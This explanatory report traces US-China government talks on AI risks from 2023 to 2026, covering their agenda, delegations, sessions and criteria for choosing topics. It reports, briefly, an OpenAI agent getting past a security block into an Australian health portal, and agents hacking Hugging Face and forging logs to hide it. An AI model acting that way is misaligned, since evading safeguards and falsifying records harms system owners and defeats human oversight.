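# Official AI risk talks between major powers: choosing the agenda, running the meetings and judging the results

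## What official AI risk talks are, and how the United States and China came to hold them

Official AI risk talks are meetings in which government officials from different countries discuss the dangers of artificial intelligence. The most closely watched are those between the United States and China, whose companies build most of the world's strongest AI systems. The two governments agreed to talk in November 2023 and met once, in Geneva in May 2024. They held no other formal session on AI until September 2026, when they made the talks a standing dialogue. China calls it the China-U.S. AI Dialogue, while the United States calls it the U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue, after President Donald Trump's preferred term for AI.

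The United States and China have reasons to talk about AI risks even while they compete to build AI. Criminals and terrorists can use it to attack either country, and one country can mistake a malfunction in the other's AI system for a deliberate attack. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University made both points just before the two presidents met in Beijing in May 2026, according to the newsletter article *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. Xiao thought a "sweeping cooperation framework" was unrealistic and recommended narrow talks on risks that both sides clearly share.

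### Dialogue, negotiation and treaty

In a dialogue, officials exchange views and information. They don't have to agree on a text, and neither government takes on any obligation to the other. In a negotiation, each side makes concessions to reach agreement on a text or a number, and the meeting has failed if it produces nothing. One possible product is a treaty, a written agreement that binds states under international law. In the United States, a treaty also needs the consent of two thirds of the Senate. Leaders can instead issue a political statement, which is backed by their prestige but can't be enforced in court.

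The results of the Washington summit of September 2026 include examples of these forms. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), the official Chinese list, includes a 30-billion-dollar reciprocal tariff reduction that trade officials had bargained over for months. It also says that the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", which means the memorandum still has to be negotiated. The AI item requires much less. It establishes a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" and a communication channel for AI incidents.

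The talks are possible in large part because they commit each side to so little. After the Beijing summit, Fox News asked Trump whether the two countries might agree on guardrails for AI. He replied that guardrails are hard to propose to a competitor, and also that "we want to have some guardrails", according to the transcript in Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. A government with that attitude will not sign limits on its own industry, but it may be willing to exchange views.

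Both governments have since said how far the talks may go. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (reported in Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). The Chinese foreign ministry wants the United Nations to make global rules. Its spokesperson Guo Jiakun calls the UN the "main channel" and treats the talks with Washington as one more useful path (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026). On this point at least, the two positions are compatible in practice, since neither government expects the talks to write rules for the world.

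### The three tracks

Diplomats classify talks by who takes part. In Track 1 talks, officials speak for their governments. Track 2 talks involve only outside experts, such as academics, retired officials and company researchers, who cannot commit a government to anything. Track 1.5 talks include both groups, and the officials often attend in a personal capacity.

The tracks differ mainly in how they balance authority and candour. What officials say in Track 1 is government policy, so they tend to keep to positions that their ministries have cleared. Experts in Track 2 can speculate, admit weaknesses and try out ideas, but they then have to persuade someone in office to listen. This difference shapes the customs of each track. *International AI safety dialogues*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's (IAPS) guide for organisers of such meetings, recommends keeping confidential who said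 what. Meetings usually use the Chatham House rule, which lets participants use what they heard but not reveal who said it. Hiding the guest list as well makes it easier for some people to attend but can make the meeting look less credible, so IAPS suggests naming only some participants as a compromise.

After a Track 1 meeting, each government normally publishes its own summary, called a readout. The two readouts often differ, and outsiders learn much of what they know about these talks by comparing the two.

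### Frontier models, agents and open weights

Three technical terms come up throughout the talks. The first is "frontier model", which means one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A model that qualified last year may not qualify today, and governments have no settled test for which models do. Quartz (2026) reported in July that the consultant Paul Triolo expected the two sides to start the September talks with basic terms, "like what defines a frontier AI model".

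An AI agent is a model that takes actions, such as running code or using websites, over many steps with little supervision. This matters to diplomats because an agent can make a mistake inside someone else's computers in another country. *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (卢, 2026), a Chinese state television report, describes such a case from June 2026. An agent from the American company OpenAI was collecting Australian medical data when a security measure blocked it. It found a way around the block and entered the data portal of a government health institute. OpenAI noticed only in August and told the Australian authorities on 10 September.

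An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its trained parameters, the numbers that encode what it learned. Anyone can then download the model, run it and alter it, and the developer cannot take it back. News reports and officials often call these models "open-source". Chinese developers publish many of them, and Xi Jinping has presented China as the leading advocate of open-source AI. Yet by the summer of 2026, Quartz reported, Chinese authorities were discussing curbs on foreign access to their most capable models, while the US government was considering limits on American companies' use of Chinese ones.

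### The first round, 2023 to 2024

Presidents Xi Jinping and Joe Biden met near San Francisco in November 2023, and their governments agreed to open a dialogue on AI. Officials needed six months to arrange the first session, which took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. It was the two governments' first formal meeting devoted to AI.

The meeting was also the last of that round. Geopolitechs reports that it established a forum for talks and that the tone was fairly good. Each side published its own readout and said it wanted to continue, but there was no joint statement or common project. The two delegations had come with different ideas of what the talks were for.

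In November 2024 Biden and Xi met for the last time, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Lima, and affirmed that humans, not AI, should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. *China-US launch AI dialogue* credits the May session in Geneva with producing this agreement. The order of events allows that, but Geneva's influence is uncertain because the session produced no text on the subject and the commitment came out of a meeting between presidents. The agreement was a political statement of the kind described above, and it did not restart the dialogue.

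### The freeze

No second session followed. Trump returned to office in January 2025, and Geopolitechs describes his administration as lukewarm about the talks, though some observers had expected him to revive them. The administration's technology diplomacy with Beijing centred on export controls, the American legal limits on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment abroad, which Beijing wanted loosened. The two governments held no separate meeting on AI safety.

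Commentators in May 2026 spoke of a two-year freeze. The next session at which officials discussed AI came 28 months after Geneva. By then, the strongest models had changed a great deal, and the American officials who had prepared the Geneva meeting belonged to a previous administration.

Members of the Chinese policy community called for the talks to resume well before the governments acted. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences asked for the Track 1 dialogue to be revived. At the Munich Security Conference in February, Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks.

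### Mythos and the Beijing summit

In April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model whose most striking ability was in cybersecurity. It could, largely by itself, find flaws in widely used software that the makers did not know about and write code to exploit them. This had been slow work for a small number of highly skilled people. Anthropic reported that Mythos had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The company withheld the model from general release and gave it to selected organisations so that they could repair their software first.

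Governments worried about how easily such a skill could spread. A hacking team takes years to train, whereas a model can be copied, stolen or matched by a competitor. A criminal group that obtained a model with these abilities could attack banks or power grids in either country.

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that AI had made a "step function jump" with Mythos, and that OpenAI and Google would soon make similar ones. In the same answer, which Geopolitechs reproduces, he said the two "AI superpowers" would start talking and would set up a protocol of best practices to keep such models away from non-state actors. On 13 May the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, one of the country's oldest foreign policy think tanks, published an essay that also used Mythos to illustrate how fast AI capabilities and their risks were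 advancing.

There is a good case that Mythos triggered the talks, but the evidence is indirect. It comes from Bessent's remarks and what experts wrote, because the official Chinese announcement gave no details about the scope of the talks. The calls at Davos and Munich also predate the model. Mythos probably influenced Washington more than Beijing. Chinese experts had been asking for talks since January, while the American side had been lukewarm and changed its mind within weeks of the model's appearance.

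The presidents settled little in Beijing. The Chinese foreign ministry said they had held a constructive exchange on AI and agreed to launch a government-to-government dialogue, and Guo Jiakun repeated this on 19 May. The White House had made no formal announcement by then. According to press reports that month, the agenda was unexpected model behaviour, autonomous weapons, and attacks by non-state actors using open-source tools. Bessent listed the coming talks among the visit's three most important achievements and thought they could begin within four to eight weeks.

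Quartz reported that in late July the United States and China had still not set the dates, place, participants or agenda for their AI risk talks. Chinese ministries were expected to spend the following month deciding among themselves whom to send. One source said China preferred technical engagement to political talks.

### New York and Washington

The session finally took place in New York on the weekend of 19 and 20 September, days before Xi's state visit. It was part of the eighth round of the two countries' trade consultations. Vice Premier He Lifeng and Bessent led the talks, according to a Chinese state television report, 央视新闻's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that Bessent's main concern there was the incident channel.

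China's commerce ministry called the New York session the "first dialogue" on AI, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The ministry was counting only AI talks held within the trade consultations. New York was the second formal session since 2023, after Geneva, and the first under Trump.

Xi was in Washington from 23 to 25 September. The two governments then published nearly identical sentences about AI, which differ only in what they call the technology and when the next exchange will happen. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) promises it "by November 2026", and the Chinese text promises it "in November 2026". Both use the word "next", which implies that both governments regard New York as the previous exchange.

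Opinions of the summit differed. The Chinese state television report called the incident channel an important breakthrough that upgraded May's agreement in principle. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, though it cited analysts who valued the new working groups as a way to stop disputes from escalating. The texts favour the more cautious view, since they set up talks and an incident channel but don't specify what either side would say.

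### Shenzhen and the November session

The APEC summit in Shenzhen on 18 and 19 November was the obvious occasion for the next exchange. Bessent previewed it in a speech in New York on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) summarised the plan as a new Shenzhen dialogue for sharing testing methods. ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a fuller report of the speech, is vaguer. It says that the presidents' meeting "will advance" the dialogue and that Bessent expects the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, but it gives no date or delegation. Two days before the presidents met, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still described the talks as due.

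Trump and Xi met on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi asked for closer communication on AI safety risks and that the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole. A longer Chinese readout, in 第一财经's *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (2026), adds that Trump named super intelligence as a field for cooperation, along with farm goods and energy, and that He Lifeng attended. Neither readout mentions a session of the AI dialogue. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved.

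As of 5 December 2026, there is no known official record from either government of a separate session in November. Officials may have met on the margins of the summit without announcing it. The governments may have counted the presidents' own conversation as the promised exchange, which the loose American wording would allow. Or the session may have been delayed, as the first one was over the summer. The quick reporting of the September talks makes an unannounced meeting on the scale of New York less likely. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) appeared on 21 September, a day after those talks, and the commerce ministry confirmed them three days later. Nothing comparable has appeared in the sixteen days since Shenzhen. The only confirmed formal sessions are therefore those in Geneva and New York.

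The presidents' next chance to meet is the G20 summit, which the United States will host in Miami in mid-December. Under the September understandings, each leader intends to attend the other's summit, so Xi should be there. It would be their fourth meeting of the year. Neither the Chinese list of September outcomes nor the Shenzhen readouts mention an AI session in Miami. The G20 itself is unlikely to schedule one, since Washington has asked the group not to take up AI governance.

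## Choosing the topics, and why these three were put together

On 6 May 2026, a week before Trump arrived in Beijing, the Wall Street Journal reported that the two governments were considering official talks on AI. The newspaper named three risks the talks might cover: unexpected model behaviour, autonomous weapons, and attacks by non-state actors using open-source tools. Neither government has published such a list, although later coverage often treats these three risks as the agenda.

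The sourcing is thin. Digital Watch's *US and China reportedly weigh AI risk talks ahead of leaders' summit* says the Journal relied on "people familiar with the matter". That account cites only one official, Liu Pengyu, the Chinese embassy's spokesperson in Washington, who said that China was ready to communicate about reducing AI risks. Reuters' *US, China weigh launch of official discussions on AI, WSJ reports* (2026), published the same evening, said that the agency could not immediately verify the story.

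Other outlets also changed the status of the list as they repeated it. The Decoder's *The US and China are considering formal talks on AI* cites the Journal as describing regular meetings on risks "like" these three, which makes them examples. The Wire China, a news magazine, later described them as the topics scheduled for the presidents' summit, but noted that nobody had officially confirmed this.

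Other evidence from the time makes the list plausible. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Ahead of Beijing*, written after the American think tank's staff visited Shanghai and Beijing in April, cites a Wall Street Journal profile of Bessent that described a standing effort inside the administration to monitor AI risks from runaway systems to catastrophic misuse. Euronews (2026) expected the summit to deal with AI-enabled warfare, along with Iran and Taiwan. This evidence concerns American interest in the topics. Laurie Chen reported for Reuters that Beijing had proposed a formal mechanism led by Bessent and the vice finance minister, Liao Min. China therefore seems to have helped design the format, but no public evidence shows that it proposed the three topics. The list is best read as what some officials had in mind in early May.

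### How the agenda moved

Bessent's public remarks in May were mostly about non-state actors. He described the talks as "aimed at halting proliferation of powerful AI models" to such groups, according to AsiaOne's *US, China to hold AI talks in September, sources say* (2026). The Chinese foreign ministry described the talks much more broadly. On 19 May its spokesperson, quoted in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), named no particular risk and said that the two countries should promote the development of AI and improve its governance.

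By July, analysts had a clearer idea of Beijing's priorities. They told Reuters, in a story carried by AsiaOne, that China wanted to discuss Mythos, American control over the release of future frontier models, and possible American restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. All of these depend on decisions in Washington. Open-weight models were also on the May list, but because of American worries that criminals would use them rather than Chinese worries about restrictions.

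The American plan had grown by early September. Washington wanted to cooperate on monitoring AI-directed cyberattacks and had suggested that AI companies in both countries "police themselves" and share information, according to a source quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *US, China to discuss AI safety risks, cooperation on cyberattacks*. It also wanted to raise distillation, the training of one model on another's output, which American officials accuse Chinese companies of doing without permission. Asia Times expected intellectual property to be near the top of the agenda. It also reported that Chinese state media and commentators thought Washington had asked for the talks because it feared losing the AI race.

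Days before the New York session, Bessent told Axios in a statement that he was open to discussing "shared risks" and expected the talks to cover "both open and closed weight models" (Curi and Caputo, 2026, *Scoop*). Including closed models was a useful change. The leading American companies keep their strongest models closed, so talks about open models alone would have been mostly about Chinese products. The same week, the Chinese foreign ministry called for "open and inclusive development", rejected American companies' calls to slow down and warned against "fear-mongering".

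The September summit texts named no topics. Both governments agreed to exchange views on "risks and benefits". The word "benefits" is closer to China's May statement, which emphasized development, than to anything Bessent had said about the talks. It may have been a concession to Beijing, or wording that neither side had reason to resist. More specific discussions continued. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) described a proposed system for notifying the other side of AI incidents that threaten national security. In October officials were discussing whether AI cooperation could be a result of the Shenzhen summit, according to The Star's *US and China race to shape AI agenda ahead of Xi-Trump talks* (2026).

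By his speech of 10 November, as reported in The Straits Times, Bessent was describing three procedures: exchanging best practices for testing advanced models before release, keeping human judgement in command, and alerting each other to serious incidents. Governments can agree on such procedures without settling which danger matters most. An alert system, for example, could cover both malfunctions and criminal attacks.

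After Shenzhen, the two governments again described their talks differently. Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). His wording varied within the interview, from "any military decisions" to a "major military operation". In Xinhua's readout, Xi says that the two countries should coordinate against AI security risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". The two accounts are compatible, but the readout presents this as Xi's proposal and doesn't mention the military.

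### AI or super intelligence

The governments also disagree about what to call the subject. The White House said in September that the two leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News. The Chinese government's text, published a day after the American one, uses "AI" throughout. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces both texts, and the incident channel is for "SI incidents" in the American one and "AI incidents" in the Chinese one. In Xinhua's Shenzhen readout, Xi speaks of artificial intelligence and Trump of super intelligence.

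Beijing may have accepted the American term, but it has not used it in its own English texts. The dispute probably matters little for now, since both sides are clearly talking about the same technology, but it could cause trouble later. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for hypothetical systems far more capable than any human, whereas Trump uses it for AI in general. Neither text defines its term. An official deciding whether to report a faulty medical chatbot or a hijacked coding agent would need a definition of "incident" that doesn't depend on the name of the dialogue.

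### Five tests for a topic

Neither government has explained how it chooses topics. But the remarks of officials and analysts, and what the two sides have left out, suggest five tests a topic should pass before it goes on a shared agenda.

- **Both sides are exposed.** The Carnegie Endowment (2026) argued before the Beijing summit that a model can be misused to cause catastrophic harm anywhere, whether it comes from San Francisco or Shenzhen. Bessent had warned of AI attacks on American banks. Chen reported a matching Chinese fear that attackers would use Mythos against Chinese software and financial systems.
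- **Neither side has to give up a lead.** Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. A topic that requires limits on his country's companies is unlikely to get far with him.
- **Officials can discuss it without revealing secrets.** Senator Richard Blumenthal told Semafor that he would be "very wary" of an AI channel with China because it would probably involve intellectual property theft. Methods for testing models are safer to share than the models themselves.
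- **Each government has an office that owns it.** When Reuters asked about the talks in July, it sent questions to five Chinese bodies, among them the planning commission, the cyberspace regulator and the industry ministry. If nobody owns a topic, nobody can prepare for the meeting or act on it afterwards.
- **A recent event makes it urgent.** Mythos did this for cyberattacks. For unexpected model behaviour, the clearest case came in July, when nearly 700 AI agents built on OpenAI models hacked the AI company Hugging Face and forged logs to hide what they had done, as The Jerusalem Post reported.

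A recent event helps to keep a topic on the agenda but isn't necessary to put it there, which limits the last test. Unexpected behaviour was on the reported list in May, two months before the Hugging Face attack, so some officials evidently considered it important without a public emergency.

### What stayed off the agenda

Chip export controls, which China wants loosened, are the most important omission. Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander explain the case for leaving them out in a Brookings Institution commentary, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026). They argue that the talks should be an exchange of technical practice in which neither side offers concessions. Including chips would turn the exchange into a bargain. The United States might, for instance, allow China better chips in return for limits on Chinese open-weight models, a trade they reject outright.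 They also warn against Washington using safety talks to hold back Chinese AI.

Some supporters of tighter export controls also want to keep them out of the dialogue, including Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official who wants the United States to keep the largest possible lead over China. He argues that even tighter controls would not prevent cooperation on AI safety. The arrangement is less attractive to Beijing, which gets talks on the risks that worry Washington while the controls that restrict its own industry remain in place.

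Officials have so far kept the dispute over chips out of the AI discussion without having to settle it, though the New York meetings covered trade and rare earths as well as AI. On 16 November, three days before the presidents met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips and extended the restrictions to overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. Bessent still counted the understanding on military AI among the trip's main achievements.

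Chinese access to American models is a harder case. Anthropic's programme for giving Mythos to defenders had expanded to 150 organisations in 15 countries by July, but none were Chinese, and the company refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. A Chinese bank therefore cannot use the model to find its weaknesses before attackers, who may obtain similar tools, find them. That is a real shared risk, but access would give a competitor the capability that the US government was restricting to approved American users. MacCarthy and Schonander quote Paul Triolo, who calls the idea "politically radioactive", and recommend keeping it off the agenda. They also advise against pressing China to abandon open-weight models, and would limit talks on the subject to technical discussion of how to make such models safer.

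### Where the two countries' documents agree

Officials can also look for topics in what each country has already written. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compares 44 policy and company documents, 30 from China and 14 from the United States, which the researchers read in the original languages. The documents include laws, technical standards, company white papers and the papers that accompany new models. The researchers left out international declarations because they wanted to know what each country tells its own people, which may be a better guide to its real concerns than what it signs at a summit.

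The team read each document line by line and labelled passages by the risk or governance method they discussed. This produced 430 quotations, 241 Chinese and 189 American. Two researchers then separately graded the overlap on each subject. "Strong" meant that most or all of the material agreed, "moderate" meant some agreement with important differences, and "weak" meant that most of it diverged. They settled disagreements by discussion and did not formally measure how consistent the labelling was.

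Overlap was strong on two risks, poor reliability and too little information for users about how a system works. It was moderate on five, including dangerous capabilities and weak cybersecurity, and weak only on privacy. There was less agreement about what to do. Overlap was moderate on model evaluations and adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model fail, but weak on risk assessments and disclosure of information. If those grades still hold, Bessent's proposed exchange on testing has more basis in existing policy than the incident channel, which depends on disclosure.

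The grades fit some of the three May topics better than others. On unexpected model behaviour, the two countries agree most about ordinary malfunction. Standards bodies in both countries define reliability in terms of a system doing what it should. The researchers found some Chinese concern about models that copy themselves or evade human oversight, but American documents discussed these risks far more. Chinese concern may have grown since then. Staff from the Institute for Security and Technology went to China in April 2026 to ask whether loss of control was a shared worry, and concluded that it was.

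China and the United States can use the same words about misuse to mean different things. A research academy linked to China's industry ministry tests models for information about hazardous chemicals, but classes this as illegal content, alongside gambling and pornography. The question in American policy was how much a model would add to what an attacker could already find on the internet. Two officials could therefore agree to "test for chemical risks" and then run different tests, with the Chinese test checking whether the model produces forbidden text and the American one checking whether it makes an attack easier.

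Autonomous weapons are not among the eight risks that Siddiqui and colleagues graded, so the comparison can't support their inclusion. It is also dated, because the researchers collected the documents in April 2024. Of the 189 American quotations, 161 come from the executive branch, many of them from a Biden order that Trump later rescinded. Nearly half of the Chinese quotations come from companies. The study is a good guide to where technical staff might understand each other, but a weaker guide to what the current governments want.

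### Scoring six topics

The table below scores the three May topics on the five tests, along with three others: export controls, copying models through distillation, and job losses from AI. The scores are judgements, and officials from the two countries would dispute some of them.

| Topic | Both exposed | No lead given up | No secrets needed | Clear owner | Recent event |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
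| Unexpected model behaviour | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Autonomous weapons | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | Yes |
| Misuse of open-weight models | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Chip export controls | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Copying of models | No | No | No | Partly | Yes |
| Job losses | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Unexpected model behaviour is a suitable topic because neither country's lead depends on its models misbehaving, though companies may be reluctant to describe their failures in detail. Autonomous weapons clearly fall to the two defence ministries, and the wars in Gaza and Iran have made the subject urgent, but much of the useful detail is secret. Whether either side would lose a lead depends on what it is asked to do. The Washington defence think tank CNAS (2026) argues that the two countries could adopt measures against accidents without putting unrealistic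 limits on military innovation. A ban on a class of weapon would be more likely to make one side give up a lead.

China's willingness to cooperate on the misuse of open-weight models, too, depends on what it is asked to do. It would lose little by sharing information about attackers but a great deal by restricting the release of its models, because Chinese companies have used open release to spread their technology abroad. Mythos is an awkward example for this topic because it is a closed American model. Washington worries that a Chinese model of similar ability will follow and that anyone will be able to download it.

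Counting how many tests a topic passes is a mistake, because export controls pass three and are still the clearest example of a topic to leave out. A topic is unsuitable if only one side is exposed or if one side must give up a lead, even when there is a public rulebook and a responsible ministry. Copying of models fails both of these tests. American companies complain of it and Chinese companies are accused of it, and proving the accusation could require the Americans to reveal how they detect it. Washington planned to raise it in September anyway. A government can use a meeting to make such a complaint, but the complaint is not thereby a good subject for joint work.

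Job losses fail only the urgency test, because they build up over years without a single event that forces ministers to meet. Both governments worry about them, and labour officials could exchange information without revealing anything sensitive. Surprisingly, nobody has reported them as a topic for these talks. The five tests identify what the two sides could discuss, but they don't explain why these three topics were chosen.

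### What the three topics have in common

A likely explanation is that each country can handle its own job losses without hearing from the other, whereas the three May topics can produce a crisis between them. All three involve serious harm that neither government decided on, whether it comes from a system's error, weapons that react faster than commanders can intervene, or a third party. The country that suffers the harm may take it for an attack.

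The Hugging Face case shows how this could happen. If the victim had been a Chinese ministry, its investigators would have found a large, coordinated intrusion by software made by an American company, with forged logs to cover it up. Those are also the signs of a state operation. OpenAI would have explained, correctly, that its agents had acted on their own, but a Chinese security official would have found that hard to believe.

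The danger with weapons is that two automated systems respond to each other. A drone might classify an unexpected movement as hostile and fire, and the other side's defences might return fire before anyone had checked whether the movement was hostile. Each government would know that it had not ordered the first shot, but neither could be sure about the other. With misuse, the confusion comes from the tool's origin. If a criminal group used a Chinese open-weight model to attack an American bank, investigators might identify the model and suspect Beijing. Bessent already speaks of "dangerous" Chinese models that people are using in cyberattacks, which shows how readily accusations extend to a model's maker.

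Several sources support parts of this explanation. Xiao Qian, the Tsinghua scholar cited in the previous section, made the argument about malfunctions and mistaken attacks. Bessent said in November that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". Axios' *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails* (2026) identified a common interest in keeping rogue systems out of the wild. Digital Watch comes closest to joining all three topics, arguing that even brief talks could help by creating crisis channels for military AI, model failures and misuse by non-state actors. None of these sources says the topics were chosen because each could lead to harm that no government had decided to cause, so that part is inference. The officials who spoke to the Journal may have had a simpler reason, such as combining the favourite topics of three different offices.

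The explanation also fits autonomous weapons less well than the other two. A government chooses to build and deploy such a weapon and decides in advance what it may attack, so only the particular strike may be unintended. A state that loses a ship to one has good reason to hold the owner responsible, whatever the software did.

### The case for separating them

The main objection to the grouping is practical, because different organisations handle each topic. AI companies and civilian testing bodies deal with unexpected model behaviour, the armed forces deal with weapons, and police and cybersecurity agencies deal with misuse. Their secrecy rules also differ, so a company engineer can describe a test for faulty code at a meeting where a military officer could say almost nothing about a targeting system.

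The remedies have little in common either. Developers can reduce unexpected behaviour through better training, testing and monitoring. Governments can write rules for weapons that specify when a human must approve an attack. Neither approach does much about a criminal who downloads an open-weight model and removes its safeguards. The useful steps there are repairing vulnerable software and catching the people responsible. A single meeting on all three problems could easily produce general statements about human control and no work that specialists in any of them could use.

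Analysts who propose their own agendas tend to choose narrower ones. MacCarthy and Schonander recommend discussing cyberattacks, AI help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and reliability failures that could damage critical infrastructure. Their list does not include autonomous weapons. Triolo does include "autonomous military escalation", but only as one of several subjects for a crisis mechanism, along with biosecurity and model theft. Governments that cooperate on AI testing have also kept the scope narrow. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which began in November 2024 without China, works on research and common approaches to testing advanced systems.

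The better-known classifications of AI risks also divide the field differently. The International AI Safety Report, a scientific review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and backed by some thirty governments, uses three categories: malicious use, malfunctions, and systemic risks such as effects on employment. China's AI Safety Governance Framework of 2024 separates risks inherent in the technology from risks in its application, which is roughly a split between technical safety and misuse. Texts that people from both the United States and China have endorsed draw a similar line. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) collects several of these, including the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, which both governments signed. The declaration distinguishes "intentional misuse" from "unintended issues of control".

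Two of the May topics fit easily into these schemes. Unexpected behaviour is a malfunction, and attacks by non-state actors are misuse. Autonomous weapons don't fit well, because a government uses them on purpose and considers that use legitimate. An official preparing the talks would therefore find shared vocabulary and published research for the first two topics, but have to look to military doctrine and arms control for autonomous weapons.

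The two governments have already begun to treat the military side separately. In September they put military crisis communication in its own memorandum, outside the AI dialogue. Bessent's November understanding on human involvement, like the nuclear one in 2024, came from the presidents. Grouping the three topics makes most sense for the incident channel, because an official who receives an alert may not yet know whether a fault, a weapon or a criminal caused the damage. For the detailed work, the case for separate discussions is stronger.

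## Choosing the delegations and the format

Two governments that agree on the topics can still waste a meeting by sending the wrong people or expecting different things from it. The usual example is the Geneva session on 14 May 2024.

### What went wrong in Geneva

Tarun Chhabra and Seth Center led the American side. Chhabra was senior director for technology at the National Security Council, which coordinates foreign and defence policy in the White House, and Center was the State Department's acting envoy for emerging technology. Their Chinese co-chair was Yang Tao, head of the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson* (2024) lists the agencies represented: the White House and the State and Commerce departments for the United States, and the foreign, science and industry ministries, the planning commission,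 the cyberspace regulator and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office for China.

The Americans wanted to discuss the technical risks of advanced systems. Before the meeting, a senior official said they were not seeking particular "deliverables", or agreed results, according to Radio Free Asia's *US, Chinese officials head to Geneva for AI talks*. SecurityWeek's *China and US Envoys Will Hold First Top-Level Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* reported that they planned to explain how Washington was handling the risks at home, through voluntary commitments from leading companies and required safety tests. They had also ruled out technical collaboration, according to *U.S. and China Seek AI Agreement*, which summarises Washington Post reporting. During the meeting they complained about China's misuse of AI.

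The Chinese delegation had a broader agenda, which included global governance and the role of the United Nations. It also protested against American technology restrictions and, according to the online magazine China-US Focus, tried to get them reversed. Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted by the South China Morning Post (2024), thought Beijing was also motivated by the insight and influence it expected to gain from international discussions of AI, and by a wish to look like a responsible power.

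Ryan Hass, who worked on Xi's 2015 state visit from inside the White House, called the session "shambolic" and "diplomatically unprepared" in the Brookings podcast *From Geneva* (2026), saying that the two sides arrived with different expectations about the agenda and what they would achieve. Hass had left government long before 2024 and was judging from outside, but other accounts support this view. Singer (2026) writes in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* that the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted export controls lifted. MacCarthy and Schonander, the latter a former State Department diplomat, describe the same mismatch and say that it pulled the discussion towards politics and trade.

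The lists of agencies don't fully fit this account. China sent officials from its science and industry ministries, and the two Americans in charge held policy jobs. Neither government published the names of the other participants, so outsiders can't count the engineers on each side. MacCarthy and Schonander also describe the meeting as focused on military AI, yet neither list includes a defence ministry. The two sides differed more clearly in leadership and purpose. Yang's department manages China's whole relationship with the United States, and the chip restrictions were one of Beijing's main grievances in that relationship, so they would have come up even if more engineers had attended.

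Beijing's account of the meeting is much more favourable. In a readout translated by Geopolitechs, the Chinese foreign ministry called the exchange in-depth, professional and constructive, and said both sides had reaffirmed what their presidents agreed in San Francisco. It reported the protest over restrictions as an ordinary part of the meeting. Global Times' *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* cited observers who blamed Washington's "obsession" with competition for holding back cooperation. Experts interviewed for the China Daily article *Talks open window for cooperation* (Xu and Yang, 2024) thought the meeting had created a useful platform.

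The Chinese version is partly fair, because the Americans had said in advance that they wanted only an exchange of views, and they got one. But that round of talks never had the second meeting it needed to count as a platform.

### Which ministry leads

In 2026 economic officials took over the talks. Bessent leads for the United States, with Trade Representative Jamieson Greer, and Vice Premier He Lifeng's economic team represents China. All three already handled trade. In May 2025 the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures a Historic Trade Win* named them as the two countries' representatives for continuing economic discussions, and they took on AI later.

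Washington seems to have chosen its lead based on who handles China rather than who handles AI. A senior administration official told Curi and Caputo that Bessent and Greer were "the point guys on China". Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had led the AI discussions at a G20 gathering in North Carolina earlier that month.

This arrangement has advantages. Bessent and He Lifeng already meet regularly and can take a question directly to their presidents. Bessent, the Treasury secretary, also has some standing on AI. Curi and Caputo report that companies and operators of critical infrastructure trust him, and that he had helped repair relations between the administration and Anthropic.

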